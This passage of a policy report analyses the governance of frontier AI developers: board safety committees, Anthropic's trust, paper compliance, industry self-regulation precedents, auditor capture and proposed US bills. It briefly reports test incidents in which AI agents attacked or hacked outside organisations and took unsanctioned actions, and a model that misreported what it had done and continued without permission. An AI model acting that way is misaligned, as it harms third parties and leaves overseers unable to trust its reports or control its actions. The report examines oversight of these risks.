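On paper, these are the strongest powers in any of the five cases, and state officials have a basis for checking that OpenAI respects them. But the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board when the terms took effect. They would have to halt a product after hearing, as company directors, how much the company needed it. Employees and investors could also pressure them, as they did the directors in 2023.

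### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that has no economic value but lets it elect directors. It does not review models for release. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees and is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one appointment.

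In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined its trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs became the fourth trustee in October, alongside Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later want an executive job has a reason to avoid upsetting executives, much like an official who hopes to join a company he regulates. Banning such moves for about two years would remove most of the temptation.

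*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) shows that the Trust did not have a majority on the board in early October, although the charter then in force let it fill four of the seven seats. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have won a vote that split along those lines. The Trust could change that by filling its empty seat.

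Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for its planned share sale. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside investors than from the founders.

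Anthropic may have wanted a way to overrule the trustees. Its founders regard themselves as especially well placed to look after the mission, and such a power would be useful if the trustees turned out to be foolish. Kahn describes critics with the opposite worry, that the public will buy shares and get little say. But someone relying on the Trust to restrain Amodei needs to know how many votes it would take to overrule it, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions, whereas Anthropic's own descriptions mention choosing directors and giving advice. An adviser should ask to see any clause that grants a veto.

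Because the Trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have a fully independent committee on nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its control has allowed an executive to help oversee the board's membership.

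Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee of directors, which is closer to what the Accord describes. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body, and the same could be said of this committee. Narasimhan does at least come from an industry that holds back products until trials are finished. The committee would still need technical advice from people who don't report to Amodei, and a rule for when its two members disagree.

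The committee could also come under heavy commercial pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their own successors. If so, a committee that halted this work on safety grounds would be stopping something the business plan depends on.

### What the Accord's committee would need to stop a release

The Accord's committee of independent directors must receive reports and see that problems get fixed, but neither duty gives it the power to stop a release. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu lists "police yourselves" among the Accord's terms. The committee's powers matter because it is the highest level of that self-policing.

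The full board should adopt a written rule that no frontier model goes to customers without the committee's approval. A right to object is weaker, because the model still goes out if the committee is slow or hasn't heard about it. The rule should also cover powerful models that the company uses only internally, because they can escape from a test environment or help build the next model before any release.

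Auditors and safety staff need a way to reach the committee early and without going through the chief executive. A committee that gets a 200-page report the evening before a launch can refuse approval, but it will have trouble explaining why.

A committee's refusal may not last if the full board can immediately replace the committee. A company could require a public explanation whenever the board removes a member or overrules the committee. This would help less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. Stock exchange rules may count those directors as independent because they have no job or significant business with the company, even though they owe their seats to him.

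A committee of part-time directors may understand the model less well than the engineers it overrules. That is a good reason to give the committee expert staff, but a less convincing reason to leave the decision with managers, who also have sales targets to meet.

### What its minutes would have to show

The companies have said they will "aim" to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The minutes could reveal much more about the committee's oversight than the fact that it met, and American courts have already used board records as evidence in this way. In 2015 listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed in 2019. The company's records suggested that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and that warnings known to managers had never reached it. In 2021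 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5m to settle it.

The legal standard is low, since directors mainly have to make a good-faith effort to set up an oversight system and respond to serious warnings. A committee could meet it and still approve every release, so an adviser should look for more specific entries.

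| Subject | Minutes that show little | Minutes that show oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "The committee received a safety update" | The date it received the results, and the later date on which it decided |
| Evidence | "Testing was satisfactory" | The model version tested, the failures found, and anything the auditor asked for and did not get |
| Independence | Executives attended throughout | The committee met the auditor and safety staff without executives |
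| Decision | "Members noted the report" | A recorded vote, with reasons for any dissent |
| Follow-up | "Management will address the findings" | A named person, a deadline, and evidence that the fix worked before release |

A committee that has never refused a model may still be effective. Managers who expect a refusal may delay a model themselves, and a committee can achieve as much by attaching conditions. But if it has reviewed ten models in a year without delaying one, asking for another test or attaching a condition, it most likely isn't affecting decisions.

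Outsiders will seldom see the minutes. Shareholders can sometimes obtain them, as the plaintiff against Blue Bell did, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Lawyers also often edit minutes with a lawsuit in mind. A company could instead publish a yearly list of the models its committee reviewed, with the dates of each review, the conditions the committee set and each time the board overruled the committee. Details useful to an attacker could stay confidential. The Accord doesn't require such a list, so a signatory's willingness to publish one would be informative.

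## Checking whether compliance changed what the company does

A developer can publish a safety framework, hire an auditor, hold a committee meeting and keep good minutes, and still train and release its models exactly as it would have otherwise. This is paper compliance, which means producing the documents a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule is meant to govern. Sociologists who study organisations have found that it often happens without anyone intending it, so a company in this position isn't necessarily cheating.

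### How honest people produce empty paperwork

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained the basic process in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). An organisation needs outsiders to think it is properly run, so it adopts the departments, plans and procedures they expect. These often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps them formally while staff work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling". They also studied school systems, which carefully control who counts as a qualified teacher but rarely inspect lessons. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs.

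Courts can then start to accept the procedures as proof of compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not spell out how to comply, so many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked. The employers' guess about what the law required thus became part of the law. Carpenter and Moss might not call this capture, since the personnel managers who designed the procedures may not have meant to weaken the law.

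The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can't redo everything a large organisation does, so they check whether it has a system for controlling itself. The organisation then works on making that system easy to audit. An auditor who asks only whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", as the Accord puts it, is checking that kind of system.

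A hypothetical developer requires staff to review every monitoring alert on the day it arrives. At first, one reviewer gets 40 alerts in an eight-hour day and has 12 minutes for each. A year later the company runs far more models, and the same reviewer gets 400 alerts a day and has 72 seconds for each. The log still shows that every alert was handled on time. An auditor samples 50 entries and finds them all complete, and a regulator recommends the log to other companies. Everyone has been honest, but the reviewer no longer has time to catch subtle problems.

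Paperwork can still be useful. An employee can quote a written rule to a manager who ignores it, and people hired for show sometimes take the job seriously.

### Two industries that regulated themselves

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the scheme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the leading study of the scheme, quotes a member of the association's board who described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".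 When the study was published, the association had expelled nobody for falling short of the codes.

King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and product. Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with. In one analysis they also improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which looked at how companies changed when they joined or left, membership had no detectable effect, though few companies did either.

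Over roughly the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore truthfully report great progress since joining, and only a comparison with non-members would show that the scheme probably contributed little to it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that companies chose whether to join, which could have biased the result in either direction. Their method relies on companies joining with all their plants. If pressure in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. They still found no reduction. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and number of employees, was 7% to 9% higher than it would have been without membership. The average plant was cutting this pollution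 by 6% a year, so the increase offset about a year's cuts.

A separate study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that members' accident records did improve. Perhaps this is because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours.

The scheme made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But the finding is a reason not to assume that outside certification will make an ineffective scheme work.

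The companies did benefit from Responsible Care. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the program began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The chief executives of all the operators hear the grades at a yearly meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which closed one of the two plants.

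The Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO also told the owner's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies, many of them competitors | Every US nuclear operator, with little competition between them |
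| What the scheme examined | Each company's assessment of its own practices | People at work in the plant |
| Who learned of a poor result | The trade association | Other chief executives and insurers |
| What could happen to a laggard | An offer of help | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, or closure by the Commission |
| Result | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members | Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s |

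The last row makes INPO look better than the evidence justifies. Every operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the Commission missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

INPO's inspectors looked at the work itself, and a regulator with the power to close a plant could act on what they found. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly lists an outside threat and impartial checks among the features of effective schemes. Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few and suffer from one another's accidents, but they compete much harder, and no American regulator plays a similar role for the Accord. The government showed in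 June that it could force a model off the market, but that threat does not discipline companies in the same way unless they know what kind of finding would lead to removal.

### Pairing each document with a trace

An adviser can test whether compliance exists only on paper by asking what each document should have caused, then looking for evidence that it happened. Good evidence is a change that required the company to give something up, would have been unlikely without the document, and is visible to someone other than the document's author. Scores on voluntary commitments can't replace this test because they measure disclosure.

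| Document | Trace it should leave | What a company may offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A delayed or cancelled release, with the test result that caused it | A statement that it followed the framework |
| Audit report | A fixed fault that someone else has retested | A list of planned improvements |
| Monitoring plan | Staff and computing power moved from other work | A new team without a budget |
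| Incident procedure | A report of an incident no outsider had noticed | A report issued after a journalist calls |
| Board committee's charter | An overruled executive | Minutes saying that members discussed the matter |
| Whistleblowing policy | A change made after a complaint, with the complainant still employed | A hotline |

A costly action, such as delaying a release, is stronger evidence that a framework governs decisions than one the company would probably take anyway. Suppose an adviser thinks it equally likely that the framework governs decisions and that it exists only on paper. Suppose also that a safety delay within a year has a 60% chance if the framework is real, and that a delay that only appears to be for safety has a 10% chance if it isn't. A delay then raises the adviser's confidence that the framework is real from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. No delay lowers it to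 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, which is far from conclusive because a year may pass without a dangerous model. A press release that the company would issue 90% of the time if the framework were real, and 80% of the time if it weren't, raises the adviser's confidence from 50% to only 53%.

The choice of document to test also matters. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remained its basis for managing the most serious risks, so the older document is the one to test.

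### A worked pair: OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for cyber capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes it as the point where a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches that level and OpenAI complies, there should be a halt with a start date and an end date that depends on when the safeguards are specified.

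On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run and much other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the 7 August decision.

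The trace fits in part. The framework calls for a halt, but OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue where the work met the new security requirements. The company could reply that it had specified safeguards by then, or that a model that "may" be critical does not trigger the rule. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI interprets its own framework.

**Whether it would have happened anyway.** One of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down was an incident in which its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI stopped some research work immediately after that incident, before the finding about Astra, so the framework did not cause that pause. The framework's clearest effect was a smaller change. After making its finding on 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools.

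Anyone can check the release date, but outsiders have only OpenAI's statement for the pause and the 20% figure. An auditor could confirm both from records of the company's computing jobs, which should show a two-week gap if the pause happened.

OpenAI's framework changed what the company did, but mostly after an incident the framework had failed to prevent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original version, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

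### A cancelled release and an ignored warning

OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission.

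A company that cared only about appearances would probably have released the model with a warning instead of cancelling it. The cancellation is weaker evidence about any particular document, because OpenAI said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Unless the company publishes that standard, outsiders can't tell whether it would stop the next model too. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only an upgrade.

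The next day, the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) gave evidence on the other side. It describes emails, sent months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the employees say no new security measures followed.

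OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and knows it must improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Such channels need to be backed by evidence that they changed what the company did, and in this case that evidence is missing. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools, so the two employees seem to have been worried about a real gap. Nobody has shown that closing it would have prevented the attack, though Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

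The two stories are consistent, because OpenAI may have ignored warnings before the attack and taken them seriously afterwards. An adviser should therefore date every trace. A warning that arrives when there has been no recent scandal will be a harder test.

Anthropic's conduct also changed over the summer. In mid-August it insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that by 1 September the company had temporarily paused some training. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) links the pause, along with tighter security and organisational changes, to Anthropic's own testing incidents.

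### What incident reports reveal

Those incidents show how little an outsider can see. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the three Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected at the time. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident took place in a single run, an auditor examining a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one of them.

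Anthropic deserves some credit for checking and for publishing what it found. But its disclosure came just over a week after OpenAI's, when a developer that stayed silent risked looking worse later.

A raw count of incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a company that searches harder will find more. It is more useful to know who found each incident, how long it had gone unnoticed and what the company changed afterwards. Reports from outside the companies help show who found an incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded while testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the count depends on how much the institute tested each model, so it doesn't establish that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous one.

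Reporting laws may not fill the gap. California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report that its model broke into a company's systems during a test if no one was hurt.

### What employees can add

Employees can know about problems that no report mentions, such as a warning that a manager dismissed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared executives would put profit first.

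OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay would be good evidence of changed behavior if Anthropic gave the dates and named the model.

Anonymous accounts are limited because worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think. But several accounts agree about OpenAI. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

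David Robinson's account is the most relevant to paper compliance, and he gave it under his own name. Robinson helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). He is one witness with a strong opinion, but he knew both the documents and the work they were supposed to govern.

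Speaking up can be risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both accounts could be true, and an outsider can't judge without the personnel files. Either way, colleagues who watched the dismissals may now hesitate to raise a concern.

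SB 53 gives some protection to employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to officials or to managers with the authority to act, but not if they go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. Those updates should leave a dated record of whether anyone acted on a warning, and a state investigator could ask to see it.

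Such records will matter more if developers keep their strongest models for internal use, which Mills's sources say the companies are debating. Release delays can't show whether compliance affected a model that the company never planned to release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Evidence that this requirement changed what OpenAI does would be a record of a model that failed the evaluation and that staff then could not use.

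## Choosing safeguards against capture

A safeguard against one kind of failure may not prevent others. Protecting whistleblowers, for example, does not help expose a weak test that everyone in the company trusts. An adviser should therefore identify the likely failure before choosing a safeguard.

| Failure | Safeguard | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor fears losing its client | Auditors assigned and paid through a common pool | Fees, and less choice for developers | The assigned auditor may lack the right skills |
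| Officials can't check what developers tell them | Technical staff on the regulator's payroll | High salaries | Developers can still pay more |
| Officials hope for a job with a developer | A waiting period before they can take one | Fewer good recruits | The ban also keeps out honest people |
| Nobody can see who changed a rule | Published drafts and meeting records | Staff time | Lobbyists move to channels that leave no record |
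| Only companies attend the negotiations | A funded public-interest group with a formal seat | The group's staff, and slower decisions | The group may not represent the public |
| Employees stay silent about a danger | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Investigating false alarms | Secrets may leak |
| Breaking the rule is profitable | Larger penalties | Long legal disputes | Officials may be reluctant to impose them |

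### Auditors, officials and records

Random assignment and central payment have the best experimental support, since the Gujarat trial cut false readings by about 80%. They would be harder to use in frontier AI. If only four firms can do the work, a developer knows who its next auditor might be and can offer all four other business, so the pool also needs a ban on side contracts. Another problem, which Krywko raises in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, is that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an honest auditor with an outdated test can still miss dangers. More frequent testing would help a little. Desai mentions a new service, from the accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC, that combines a conventional audit with quarterly retests of AI agents.

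A regulator with its own technical staff can check some claims without an auditor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each nuclear plant and moves them after about seven years to keep them from growing too close to the plant's managers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar examiners inside AI developers, citing the staff the Pentagon already stations in its contractors' factories. The government would decide how hazardous each model is. Two examiners at each of the Accord's six signatories, at $500,000 each for pay and overheads, would cost $6m a year, more than half of CAISI's reported budget. Developers could pay through a fee, but that also risks capture. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with them every five years, which gives the industry a regular chance to ask for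 changes.

US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. The evidence for such rules is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study led by Ed deHaan found that government securities lawyers who later joined law firms defending securities cases had generally been tougher in office, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A waiting period therefore makes most sense for officials whose decisions affect a particular developer. A one-year ban would cost an official $600,000 if they could earn that much more at the developer, and some good candidates will refuse the government job as a result. The regulator could pay part of their salary while they wait.

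Rules for officials don't cover everyone who influences policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August to become an executive at the company. He is also one of the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on implementing California's SB 53, which regulates Anthropic. He may have finished his work on it before he changed jobs. Readers can judge such cases more fairly if a report lists its authors' recent employers and the dates they worked there.

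Published records help outsiders trace influence on a rule. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal AI bill to lawmakers, and the public learned its contents only because *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that Anthropic's version could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. This weakens the case for Anthropic's sincerity, because Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block releases. Legislators could agree to publish any draft text from a company within a few days of receiving it. The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it on most pending rules to file a summary of what they said. Such a requirement imposes little burden,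 but a lobbyist can evade it by talking to a legislator's friends instead.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger form of outside scrutiny, which they called "tripartism", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). It would give a public-interest group three rights: to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator doesn't.

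Regulators often get better results by being flexible. A company that trusts its regulator may report a problem early, and the regulator may reasonably decide not to punish it. To outsiders, this can look like capture. A group with access to the regulator's files can tell the difference, and can go to court if the regulator ignores a serious breach. This oversight lets the regulator remain flexible but gives it less to gain from being lenient.

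Workplace safety offers some evidence. David Weil's "Enforcing OSHA" (1991) found that unionised US workplaces were more likely to have safety inspections, that these inspections were more thorough, and that employers paid higher penalties. But unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, and unions have members on site, which an AI group would not.

Many groups would want the seat that tripartism offers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have any "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. Tripartism would give one of these groups that insight.

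The group would need money for experts. California's utilities regulator can make a utility repay a group's costs if the group contributed substantially to a decision. An AI group with a budget of $1.2m a year would cost each of the six signatories $200,000. But companies could win over the group, or it could pursue its donors' interests. Early investors in Anthropic have funded much of the advocacy for AI safety. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the seat contestable, so that a rival can replace a group that has become too friendly with the companies. A legislator could also require the group to publish its funding. Security is a harder problem, because members would need clearance to see classified tests.

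### Making violations unprofitable

As with false audits, the penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the chance of detection. If a developer saves $5m by skipping a test and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $50m. At that rate of detection, SB 53's maximum of $1m per violation would deter only violations worth less than $100,000. A fine based on revenue, as in the EU, can be large enough. But officials may hesitate to impose a huge fine for a small breach, so a law should have several levels of penalty.

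Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Rewards may therefore matter, as well as protection from dismissal. But 30% of a $1m fine is only $300,000, which may not compensate a researcher who risks losing a career and valuable equity. A reward scheme for AI would work better with larger fines, or with a fixed payment for information that prevents serious harm.

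### Private regulators licensed by government

Some proposals would hand much of the regulator's work to private companies. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe two problems with the usual choices. Governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave decisions about public values to people nobody elected. Their solution, which they first published in 2019, has four steps:

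1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them.
4. The government audits the private regulators and checks whether they achieve the outcome.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce better regulatory technology, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of these regulators' customers.

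The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. If three licensed regulators charge the same price but typically delay a release by a month, a week and a day respectively, a developer has a strong incentive to choose the third. The other two then lose business unless they become more lenient.

Banking shows that the concern is realistic. US state and federal supervisors take turns examining some banks, and a 2014 study led by Sumit Agarwal found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched federal regulators in 2007, moving to one with a reputation for leniency. Europe's medical device system is even closer to the proposal, because manufacturers choose and pay government-approved private certifiers. One of these certifiers, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system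 of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge private regulators by results, under rules that protect the integrity of regulation. This works well for frequent harms such as payment fraud, but catastrophes are too rare. If one regulator's clients have a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster and another's have a 0.1% chance, the first group has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the second about 99%. A government would have to judge both regulators mostly by tests and near misses, so it would need much of the technical knowledge that private regulators were meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

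Under Ball's voluntary alternative, developers would gain protection from tort suits by joining a private body, but civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply to them. Ball considers it essential to have several such bodies. To discourage leniency, the government would audit them and could withdraw their licences, and a reckless or deceitful developer would lose its protection.

The threat of revoking a lenient certifier's licence has to be credible. Suppose liability protection is worth $50m a year to a developer, strict certification costs $20m and lenient certification costs $5m. If a certifier's clients lose their protection for a year when it loses its licence, the developer will still choose the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation is above 30%. Khan argues for the opposite approach to liability, in which developers remain liable for severe harms without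 a blanket exemption, so that breaching their other duties has consequences.

A legislator could remove most of developers' incentive to shop for a lenient regulator by assigning them to licensed regulators. This would give up some of the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want, but private regulators could still compete for licences.

A single private regulator would also prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis had suggested one in July, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The law generally requires brokers to join FINRA, and a federal commission must approve most of its rules. An AI body without similar backing would be closer to Responsible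 Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme.

### The three bills before Congress

None of the three main proposals in December 2026 is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Their comparison doesn't cover payment, so the table shows what each design implies about it, unless the proposal's text provides otherwise.

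| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model? | The government, if it finds the model dangerous | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary |
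| Who pays? | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Probably the taxpayer |
| Where could influence enter? | The choice of verifier, and the standards it uses | The choice of verifier, and decisions on individual licences | The writing of standards, daily contact with staff, and the Secretary's discretion |

The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. If developers can also choose their verifiers, the Act could repeat the weaknesses of the Accord's audits, although the government would have the power to block models. The MONITOR Act's licences would make a bad test result harder to ignore. But they would also make each approval worth lobbying for, and licensing delays could hurt newcomers more than established companies.

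The SAFE AI Act avoids private verifiers' conflicts of interest, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and companies could use that time to lobby over the details. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Without published criteria for these orders, the government could again withdraw a model without explanation, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

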